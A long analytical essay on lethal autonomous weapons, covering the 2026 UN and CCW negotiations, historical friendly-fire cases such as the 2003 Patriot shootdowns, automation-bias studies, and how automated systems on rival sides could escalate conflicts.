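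Under these rules a Phalanx could stay in service because it fires at missiles, for a short time, at sea, with an officer watching. A munition that searches for tanks could be lawful inside a marked square with no civilians, but only if somebody could still call it off. That condition would remove much of the munition's advantage under jamming. A drone that recognised soldiers and attacked them by itself would be illegal everywhere, even if it never made a mistake. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants a similar treaty. It would prohibit weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and regulate the rest, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

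The two-part approach gives states less to object to than a complete ban, but it also does less to slow the race that worries Altmann and Sauer. It would restrict rather than ban fast drones that attack ships, radars or uncrewed aircraft, provided their behaviour was predictable enough. Rival navies could keep competing in speed with those weapons, restrained mainly by the requirement for timely human intervention. Outsiders would find that requirement the hardest to verify.

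### The talks in Geneva and New York

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus. In *killer robots un vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), Human Rights Watch blames this rule for the lack of progress, because one country can block a proposal that all the others accept, and accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of exploiting it.

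In 2023 the parties told their group of experts to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. In September 2025, 42 states declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 5 September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached consensus in the expert group, as The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The agreed text defines the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), but the experts did not settle its legal status.

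The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no single state can block a resolution on these weapons, but its resolutions on them are not binding. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes each autumn, and the full Assembly usually follows in December. In the latest full vote on record, on 1 December 2025, states adopted the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) had passed a year earlier by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Support has held steady, while votes against, though still few, have doubled. In October 2026 the First Committee approved a new resolution with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

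States can vote for these resolutions without supporting a ban, since the 2025 text asked the Geneva experts to finish their work with a view to future negotiations. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, the text also expressed concern about an arms race, miscalculation and "lowering the threshold for and escalation of conflicts", so part of Altmann and Sauer's case now has wide support among states. About 100 countries backed binding rules at the convention's review conference in November 2026, roughly 60 fewer than had voted for the resolution a month before.

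That conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ran into the next morning. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, which failed. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), summarising a Guardian report, says that Russia obstructed tougher limits by drawing out the talks. Although Ukraine depends heavily on drones in its current war, it was among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one.

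The parties agreed only on the two-year mandate for the experts, who will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement, but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, said that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one because the experts must now develop an instrument, not just its elements. But the parties still need consensus to adopt it, so the states that blocked binding rules in November can block them again in 2028.

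### The case against a treaty

Opponents of a treaty argue first that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons as it covers any other, a position Russia and the United States have both long held. That law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. On this view, a commander who releases a munition near a village without knowing what it will hit may already be breaking those rules, and a new treaty would only repeat them. The American government also dislikes international supervision. In 2025 it voted against a separate UN resolution on military AI, which it said risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

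The ICRC replies that a user who can't predict a weapon's effects will struggle to apply existing law, and that commanders would know what they may do if the limits were specific. Existing law does even less to address the escalation risk that Altmann and Sauer describe, because it governs how armies fight and whom they may harm. An autonomous drone that sinks a warship during a tense blockade may harm no civilians and break no rule on targeting, but still start a wider war.

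Opponents' second argument is that the definition is unsettled, and a state cannot sensibly accept a ban without knowing which of its weapons the ban covers. The experts' agreement of September 2026 weakens this objection but does not remove it, because governments may still interpret the same words differently. The two-part approach also makes the definition matter less, because if it covered the Phalanx, the weapon's owners would have to observe limits on its use, most of which they probably observe already.

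Opponents also fear losing weapons that save lives, such as a ship's gun set to fire automatically. Cheap attack drones may soon make troops on land just as dependent on fast defences. Some supporters of autonomy argue that machines could fight more humanely than soldiers, because they feel no fear and can hold fire until a target is clearly identified. An exception for defence against missiles would address the first concern but would be hard to restrict to that use. An interceptor drone that can find and ram an incoming drone may also be able to ram a helicopter, and its owner could switch targets by changing the software.

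The objection that the most important states would stay out is harder to answer, because it follows from Altmann and Sauer's reasoning. If restraint is unstable when a rival delegates more to machines, a treaty without Russia, the United States and Israel would leave its members slower to react than rivals outside it. Supporters could leave the Geneva talks and write a treaty by majority, as other governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. More than 150 states still belong to the mine treaty, and most of them have given up a weapon that kills civilians for years after a war. But in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave it, because they feared Russia, which borders all five and had never joined.

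## Whether human supervisors can intervene in time

The ICRC wants a person to supervise every autonomous weapon and be able to switch it off in time. That person needs to be paying attention when something goes wrong and have enough time to act. They also need independent evidence that the weapon is wrong, because extra time is of little use if all they have is a screen that repeats the software's mistake.

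In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The crews operating the batteries had too little time, attention and independent evidence. Patriot is a land-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it, although the crew can still abort a missile in flight. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's work on operators' vigilance after the shootdowns.

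### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when it saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at it. The crew's equipment sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, a coded challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply, and the crew fired in self-defence.

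The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path and its lack of an identification friend or foe (IFF) response. The criteria covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and a Tornado coming in to land happened to fit them. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, and they had a poor picture of the aircraft around them.

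Official sources disagree about how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence says they had about a minute, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report on how the Army handled the human side of the system, says they had less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. A minute would have given the crew time to wait, but the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. With less than ten seconds, they could do little more than accept the computer's classification.

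More time might have saved the Tornado, but only because the aircraft was about to turn. The crew had no information that contradicted the computer's identification, and the missing IFF reply seemed to confirm it. People elsewhere who knew which aircraft were returning to Kuwait had the most useful evidence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that a US Central Command investigation concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement.

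Trusting the software was more dangerous because real missiles were rare. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. A crew trained mainly to recognise attacks would not know how often to expect a false alarm.

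### The second look

After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. They apparently wanted a "second look" before any shot.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare for a shot, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor turned on its seeker near the missile's expected position, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

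The new check gave the decision to a more senior officer, who then released the weapon by mistake. An Army board thought the officer had enough evidence to stop the engagement after the launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted, according to a 2004 news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

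### Twenty-three hours and fifty-nine minutes

Michael Vane, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at watching a machine that almost always works. They check less as their confidence grows, and when something goes wrong they need time to understand the situation before they can act.

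Patriot crews had also lost some of their skills for tracking other aircraft after 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had reduced its crews' training and experience because it believed automation made the job easier. Hawley argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever mode it is set to.

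He doesn't conclude that crews should fire every shot by hand, since a mass missile attack could overwhelm them. The Defense Science Board judged that eight of Patriot's nine engagements of ballistic missiles were successful and that the ninth probably was, and none of those missiles caused any damage. The automation worked well against the threat it was designed for, but most of the objects in the sky were friendly aircraft.

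The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and included incidents like those of 2003 in their training. It also changed the chain of command to increase oversight of decisions to fire. British commanders ordered changes to the Tornado's IFF so that any kind of failure would set off a cockpit warning. They also ordered aircrews to check the system with controllers after each take-off. These measures deal with the faults the inquiries found but do less about boredom. In 2017 Hawley wrote that crews still trained for less time than the job required and still made the same kinds of mistake when they met unfamiliar situations in tests.

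### When the machine has it right

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and the airliner had taken off about seven minutes earlier from an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the airliner climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members told the captain that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them.

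Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) use the case in *What is Human in Judgment?* as an example of *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is more reliable. They write that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, substituted a wrong answer. This gives Aegis slightly too much credit, because the crew had to work out the aircraft's identity from the system's data, and the ship's large displays did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing. Even so, the data were good enough to have saved the airliner.

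In a more recent mistake, on 22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg fired on two American F/A-18s in the Red Sea as they returned to the carrier it was escorting. It destroyed one and narrowly missed the other, but nobody died, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets* (2025). According to the Navy's findings, quoted in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the causes included a lack of cohesion across the carrier's group of ships and poor "forceful backup" on the Gettysburg, the Navy's term for speaking up when a colleague is making a mistake.

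One possible safeguard is to fire only if the software and the crew independently judge a target hostile. This adds protection only if the two can reach different judgements. On the Vincennes, a program that checked whether the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code could have blocked the shot. The rule would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down relied on the computer's judgement.

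### How many weapons one person can watch

Researchers who study teams of people and robots have a simple formula for how many vehicles one person can supervise. Let *A* be the time a vehicle can safely be left alone and *I* the time each intervention takes. The number of vehicles is then:

*N* = *A* / *I* + 1

Suppose a vehicle can run safely for 60 seconds without attention and each intervention takes 15 seconds. After dealing with one vehicle, the supervisor has time to deal with four others before the first needs attention again. The supervisor can therefore handle five vehicles, and a full round takes 75 seconds.

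Five vehicles is an upper limit, because it leaves the supervisor no time to pause. If the supervisor needs five seconds to remember what each vehicle was doing, each intervention takes 20 seconds and the limit falls to four. The limit of five also assumes that the vehicles need help at different times. If all five need it at once, the last waits a full minute, and any delay with the others leaves it unattended for too long.

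How long a supervisor can safely leave a weapon alone depends on how quickly it can do harm, which is part of what Scharre calls damage potential. In the earlier example of a faulty weapon that hits a lorry every 20 seconds, a supervisor who wants to save the second lorry can't leave the weapon alone for longer than 20 seconds. If the supervisor needs 15 seconds to intervene, the formula gives 20 divided by 15, plus one, or about 2.3, so one person can watch two such weapons. But the formula assumes that the supervisor can intervene in time. For a gun that needs half a second to fire at the wrong aircraft, it still gives one, even though a supervisor who needs 15 seconds can't save that aircraft.

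Grouping vehicles into swarms can increase the number one person directs, but it reduces how closely that person can check each one. If a supervisor can direct a swarm of 20 drones as easily as a single vehicle, one person with five swarms directs 100 drones. The supervisor then checks only whether each swarm is in the right area and doing roughly the right thing. Looking at every drone in one swarm for 15 seconds would take five minutes. A display of the whole group may not show that one drone has picked the wrong target, and a supervisor who does notice may have to halt all 20 to stop it.

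A swarm can also need help less often, because its members solve small problems among themselves. An operator can then leave it to navigate alone for longer, but one member can still hit a bus just as quickly. A force that states how many drones one operator controls should therefore say whether the operator chooses targets or only moves the group.

### Experiments on automation bias

In the formula, every intervention fixes the problem, but a supervisor who trusts a wrong display will not correct the fault. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how readily people change their minds when a machine advises them. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's by comparing the shape of its wings and tail with a guide.

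Each participant did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds to decide and parts of the aircraft hidden. After answering, they usually received a recommendation from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and participants could keep or change their answer. In a control condition, they received no advice and could not change their answer.

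Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. In Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, the chance of changing an answer on the algorithm's advice was 20 percent for people with very little background in AI, rose to 25 percent for those who knew a bit more, and fell to 16 percent for those who knew the most. They attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know enough to feel at ease with AI but not enough to see its limits. Participants also changed their answers more often in harder rounds. They followed a human adviser more than an algorithm when both were well tested, but preferred the algorithm when neither had finished testing.

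Changing an answer did not always show bias, since the advice was sometimes right. Participants also had little reason to trust their own judgement, because on average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than guessing would give. Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could fairly stand in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft, because there was no reason to expect the two groups to perform the task differently.

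The later study by Kahn and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, against 52 percent for the public sample. They changed their answers 14 percent of the time, against 23 percent for the public sample. They were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser was well tested, but it made little difference to them whether the adviser was human or AI. On easier rounds, where participants could check the features, the public sample followed wrong advice from the AI in 9 percent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to this error.

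The researchers suggest that military education may explain the difference between the cadets and the public, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task from the start, so they had more reason to stick to their answers. They also took the survey three years later than the public, after AI tools had become much more familiar, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. The study does show that some future officers can tell good grounds for trust from poor ones when someone states those grounds clearly. Officers using a real weapon may not get such clear information, because the weapon may be labelled "extensively tested" with no mention that nobody tested it against airliners.

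Neither experiment reproduced the boredom of a Patriot crew. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, and every round required a decision. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite finds that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. People may therefore supervise better software less well. If software makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions and a supervisor catches half, 50 remain. If an improved version makes only ten, but the supervisor now trusts it and catches only one, nine remain. The force is still much safer with the new version, but a planner who assumed that the supervisor would still catch half would have expected only five mistakes to remain.

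By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration that urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI systems to understand the systems' limits and reduce automation bias. Hawley's experience with Patriot suggests that the training would have to include cases in which the system is wrong, and that armies tend to neglect this training once the system seems to work.

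### Approval as a formality

The dispute over Lavender, an Israeli system used in the war in Gaza, concerns how carefully people check a machine's recommendations. Lavender helps to produce lists of suspected militants, but it is not an autonomous weapon, because people decide whether to attack them. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call reported, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. The two outlets said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

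The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine every target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later newspaper reporting, think the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide was likely incorrect. They believe Israel's use of the system reflected how much confidence its commanders required before an attack.

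If the first reports are right, one officer working eight-hour shifts could have gone through all 37,000 names in about 26 days. At 20 minutes a name, the same officer would have needed more than 1,500 days. If the 10 percent figure is right, about 3,700 people on the list did not belong there.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts how long officers looked. A record of each approval, like the one Altmann and Sauer propose for autonomous weapons, would help settle this. But the explanation that Kahn and colleagues prefer doesn't remove the concern that approval is a formality. If commanders set a confidence threshold, they make much of the decision at once for everyone above it. An officer who then approves each name because it is above the threshold adds little judgement, even if the file stays open for ten minutes.

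The American air campaign against Iran in 2026 raises the same question. US Central Command reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, software that combines data from many sources and helps to identify targets. According to press reports that Kahn and colleagues cite, senior commanders received information in minutes that used to take hours or days, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) write in *Beyond Killer Robots* that reports of civilian casualties reinforced concerns about such systems, and that time pressure can make human oversight "more formal than meaningful".

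A fast campaign does not by itself show that commanders approved targets without thinking, because the software may have saved time on collecting and sorting information without reducing the time for judgement. To blame a hurried approval for a civilian's death, investigators would have to know what the officer saw, for how long, and whether other available evidence would have changed the decision.

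### Moving the decision upward

Headquarters staff can have information that a battery crew lacks. According to the Ministry of Defence, a better view of the wider operation would probably have helped the battery crew in the Tornado case recognise the aircraft as friendly. The Defense Science Board found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" because American air-defence systems shared much less information than people assumed. If the communication links work, an officer with the full flight schedule should misidentify fewer friendly aircraft than two operators in a van.

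After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required them to get its specific permission for every shot. According to Hawley, ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that to be practical, and the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Patriots fired no more missiles in that campaign, so there were no more accidental shootdowns. Hawley notes that, by luck, there were also no more ballistic missiles to stop.

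The Army later tested a compromise in which a larger team at battalion level would make the firing decisions, with a better picture of the situation than the crew in the van. Hawley reported in 2007 that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent in the test. A larger team and a more senior decision-maker were therefore not enough to solve the problem. Hawley blamed inadequate training for much of it, so the test doesn't show that the idea was bad.

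Supervisors far from the weapon also depend on accounts of events from other people or programs. MIT Technology Review describes how even a Patriot crew sees the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen. An officer further up may receive only a line in a summary with a target's name, a location and a level of confidence. The summary leaves out most of what might raise doubt, such as a broken transponder or an old photograph. If software both finds the target and writes the summary, the commander may never see anything a person has checked.

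Adding levels of approval helps only if the officer at each level uses new evidence. Suppose a first officer catches 80 of 100 wrong recommendations and a second officer, using separate sources, catches 80 percent of the remaining 20. Four mistakes get through. If the second officer sees only the software's summary and the first officer's signature, and approves everything that has both, all 20 get through with the added authority of a more senior person's approval.

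Automation can also remove people who might have noticed a mistake before it reached a commander. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many of those 2,000 probably did routine work that can be automated without loss, but some would have handled the raw reports and could have asked why two of them conflicted.

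A senior commander with an hour to spare can ask for those reports, call the unit watching the target, or have someone who has not seen the software's answer assess the target. A headquarters with several hundred targets to approve in a day can make these checks for only a few of them.

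## Whether control on each side prevents escalation between them

Even if two rival headquarters each have enough time and evidence to check everything their own weapons do, each can stop only its own force, and neither knows how the other's weapons will react to its own.

Altmann and Sauer cite a similar case from April 2011, in which two booksellers on Amazon used software to price an out-of-print biology textbook. One program set its price at about 0.998 times the other seller's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each round of adjustments raised the price by nearly 27 percent. At that rate, a $100 book would pass $23 million after about 52 rounds, and the textbook reached $23.7 million. Each seller had complete control of its own program, but the price kept rising until one of them stepped in.

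The same arithmetic applies to two forces that return fire automatically. Suppose one side's drones fire nine shots for every ten they receive, and the other side's fire 13. If both sides used the first side's restrained rule, the exchange would die out. But 0.9 times 1.3 is 1.17, so each full round is 17 percent bigger than the last, and ten shots become about 48 after ten rounds. The fighting grows whenever the two ratios multiply to more than one, and each commander knows only their own side's ratio.

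### Opposing swarms

Altmann and Sauer imagine a severe crisis in which both sides think war could break out and have swarms of armed drones close to each other. A swarm may not survive an attack if it waits for a person to decide, so its software has to evade or shoot back within a split second. One swarm's sensor mistakes a glint of sunlight for the flame of a rocket, and the swarm fires. The other detects real shots and fires back, so the two are fighting before an officer on either side has seen what is happening. A sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction could start the same sequence.

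Two sides cannot rehearse an encounter between their autonomous weapons, because neither has the other's software. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, doubts that experience would help much, since both sides will keep replacing their systems and the lessons of one encounter may not apply to the next generation.

Leys also warns that software may find strategies its owners never considered. His example is AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's best player of the board game Go in 2017. Experts who studied its games against itself found the moves completely unlike human play. A weapon's software might similarly select striking first as a good tactic, and commanders might learn this only when the weapon fired.

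In one Cold War false alarm, somebody had loaded a training tape into a warning system by mistake. People had time to check such warnings, because missiles would take 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers several hours. The supervisors of two opposing swarms of autonomous weapons may have less than a second to check a warning.

A headquarters can still decide beforehand how near its swarm may go to the other side's, and whether the software should evade or shoot back when it detects an attack. If one side's drones only evade, their ratio in the earlier calculation is zero, and the exchange stops however aggressive the other side's rule is. The evading side loses more drones if the attack is real, so a commander can avoid the scenario only by accepting that loss in a crisis, when the temptation to let the drones shoot back is greatest.

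No one has yet seen two such swarms fight. Unlike a price war, in which prices can rise without limit, the battle would stop after a few minutes because the drones would run out of ammunition. People on both sides would then have to decide whether to send more weapons.

### Why markets have circuit breakers and wars do not

Stock markets have had more experience with runaway software than armies have. In the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes and then largely recovered. According to American regulators, a large investor had started a program to sell futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of share prices. The program sold faster when trading was busier, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which made trading busier and caused the first program to sell even faster.

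An automatic *circuit breaker* at the futures exchange then stopped trading in those contracts for five seconds. That was long enough to break the cycle, and prices steadied soon after trading resumed. Altmann and Sauer note that authorities had improved such mechanisms by 2017, but small crashes and interventions still happened every day.

The five-second pause worked because every order for those contracts went through one exchange, whose rules all the traders had accepted in advance. The exchange stopped them all at the same instant, so nobody lost by stopping. The stock exchanges could even cancel the most absurd trades afterwards. Two navies have no shared authority that can stop both at once, and the sinking of a ship can't be undone.

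Each navy could build a circuit breaker into its swarm, for instance by programming it to cease fire after 20 shots until an officer renews permission. If both did, the fight would pause after at most 40 shots. If only one did, its drones would stop while the other side's kept shooting. The circuit breaker therefore protects both sides only if each believes the other has installed one, which raises the same verification problem as a treaty.

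### Malfunction or order

If a weapon fires by accident and the other side has time to think about what the shot meant, its commander may still choose to fire back and consider this a moderate answer to an attack. The side whose weapon malfunctioned may not yet know about the malfunction, so it sees the reply as an unprovoked attack. The accident can then lead to inadvertent escalation, even if both commanders want to avoid a wider war.

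An essay in The Forge, a publication of the Australian defence department, cites the Vincennes as an example. The United States insisted that its cruiser had shot down the Iranian airliner by accident, but Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, called it a "barbaric massacre" and urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America. The case shows that a government may reject a true explanation, but it is poor evidence that this leads to escalation. About two weeks later, Iran accepted a UN ceasefire in its war with Iraq that it had resisted for a year. Some historians think Iran's leaders took the shootdown as a sign that the United States would fight them openly if they continued the war, and that this helped persuade them to stop.

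A state that advertises tight control over its weapons may find it harder to persuade others that an attack was an accident. If no weapon can fire without a general's permission, a rival whose ship is hit may reasonably conclude that a general approved the attack.

Some invented numbers help to test this. Suppose a rival thinks that in any week of a crisis there is a 1 percent chance that a government will order an attack on one of the rival's ships, and a 1 percent chance that one of the government's weapons will attack one by mistake. If a ship is hit, the two explanations are equally likely. If central control reduces the chance of a mistake to 0.1 percent, and the rival knows it, the chance that a hit was ordered rises to about 91 percent.

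The argument is therefore right about any single accident, but tight control also makes accidents ten times rarer. If the rival's probability of retaliating equals its confidence that the attack was ordered, the weekly chance that it retaliates for an accident falls from 0.5 percent to about 0.09 percent. The state would be worse off only if the rival overestimated its control. If accidents still happened at the old rate of 1 percent while the rival believed the rate was 0.1 percent, the weekly chance of retaliation for an accident would rise to about 0.9 percent, so exaggerating human control could be more dangerous than admitting doubts about it.

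The form of an attack also gives the rival some evidence of whether anyone ordered it. Governments that decide to start a war seldom fire one shot and then do nothing, which is partly why Petrov doubted an attack by a handful of missiles. If only one ordered attack in 20 stops after a single shot, while nearly all accidents do, then seeing one stop there changes the odds from ten to one that somebody ordered it to two to one that nobody did. The rival can check by waiting to see whether more shots follow. But it loses this clue if a fault in shared software sets off many drones at once.

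On 9 March 2022, India mistakenly fired a missile that crashed near Mian Channu in Pakistan, killing nobody. India took two days to admit the mistake. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate, although both states have nuclear weapons and India keeps its missiles under close political control. Pakistan's restraint counts against the idea that tight control makes an accident look deliberate. But the missile came alone, apparently had no live warhead and arrived at a fairly quiet time, so it was easier for Pakistan to judge than it would have been in a crisis.

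### A wargame with thinking machines

In the RAND report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) studied how machines might affect such judgements. Part of their evidence came from a wargame about a conventional conflict in which the players had AI and autonomous systems and could choose how much autonomy to give them. The systems' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended.

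The players also chose different levels of autonomy to signal resolve and commitment, so they used their authority over their weapons partly to decide how much control to give up. As with the driver who tears out the steering wheel, the signal works only if the opponent can see it, and a real opponent could not see the autonomy setting.

Wong and colleagues concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals between rivals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. A captain who sees a shell land well ahead of the ship will usually recognise a warning shot. Software that counts any nearby shot as an attack would fire back. Even if officers on the other side chose the warning shot as the mildest step available, their control over their own gun would not prevent the misunderstanding.

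The report describes itself as exploratory and recommends wargames with more scenarios. A single game cannot establish how much of the escalation came from the machines' speed. Researchers would have to run the same crisis many times, with people making every decision in some of the games. No armed force yet fights mainly with such machines, so someone presumably had to decide how the machines in the game would behave.

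CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis simulations from early 2023 that were more rigorous than the earlier wargame. They were designed as a randomised trial and tested how players responded to uncertainty about a rival great power's use of AI. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy, and they combined diplomacy, economic pressure and other means much as they would have anyway. These results don't contradict the earlier wargame, because they concern what people plan to do in a crisis, while the escalation that Wong and colleagues saw came from the speed of the machines after people had activated them.

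Chinese military writers have similar fears. In *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, Bresnick (2024) reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future war. Most of the scholars who wrote them work for the armed forces or the defence industry. Almost every article that discussed escalation argued that AI would make it harder to control, because operations would speed up, machines would take over decisions and nobody could fully explain what the machines were doing. Scholars at the National University of Defense Technology expected military AI to make the outbreak and escalation of crises harder to control.

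They are less confident than official Chinese doctrine, which holds that China can control the course of a military crisis and even profit from it. A 2013 text says that measured escalation can help to achieve political aims. The scholars serve one of the most centralised states in the world, yet they evidently don't think centralisation will be enough. But their view is a prediction, like Altmann and Sauer's, and Bresnick warns that the articles are not official guidance. He saw no sign that the government would soon change its approach.

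### When leaders choose to escalate

Good control by itself does nothing to prevent deliberate escalation, because the weapons are doing what a leader wants. It may even make an attack more attractive to a leader who would hesitate to use a force they might lose control of.

Altmann and Sauer give three reasons why leaders might use autonomous weapons more readily than crewed ones. An attack endangers none of their own soldiers, which lowers the political risk, especially in a democracy. The weapons can be cheap enough to be expendable. A swarm can attack from many directions at once, which makes defence difficult and gives an advantage to whoever attacks first. Small drones could carry only a few hundred grams of explosive, but that is enough to kill a political leader or wreck an antenna. Altmann and Sauer accept that cheapness alone does not make a weapon more likely to be used, and their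 argument depends on the three reasons together.

The Forge's essay calls the first of these a *moral hazard*, meaning that people take bigger risks when they will not bear the consequences. In February 2018, Iran sent an armed drone from Syria into Israeli airspace. According to the essay, Iran is unlikely to have taken that risk with a crewed aircraft. Israel shot down the drone and bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel struck Syrian air defences and other military positions near Damascus. The exchange ended after Russia intervened.

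Each side seems to have decided on each of its steps, although the essay presents the episode as escalation out of control. Using a drone made the first step less risky for Iran. The later steps were more serious largely because Israel sent crewed aircraft and lost one.

### What the loss of a drone provokes

Leaders may send drones more readily because no pilot can die, but they may also be less angry when they lose one. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia launched airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

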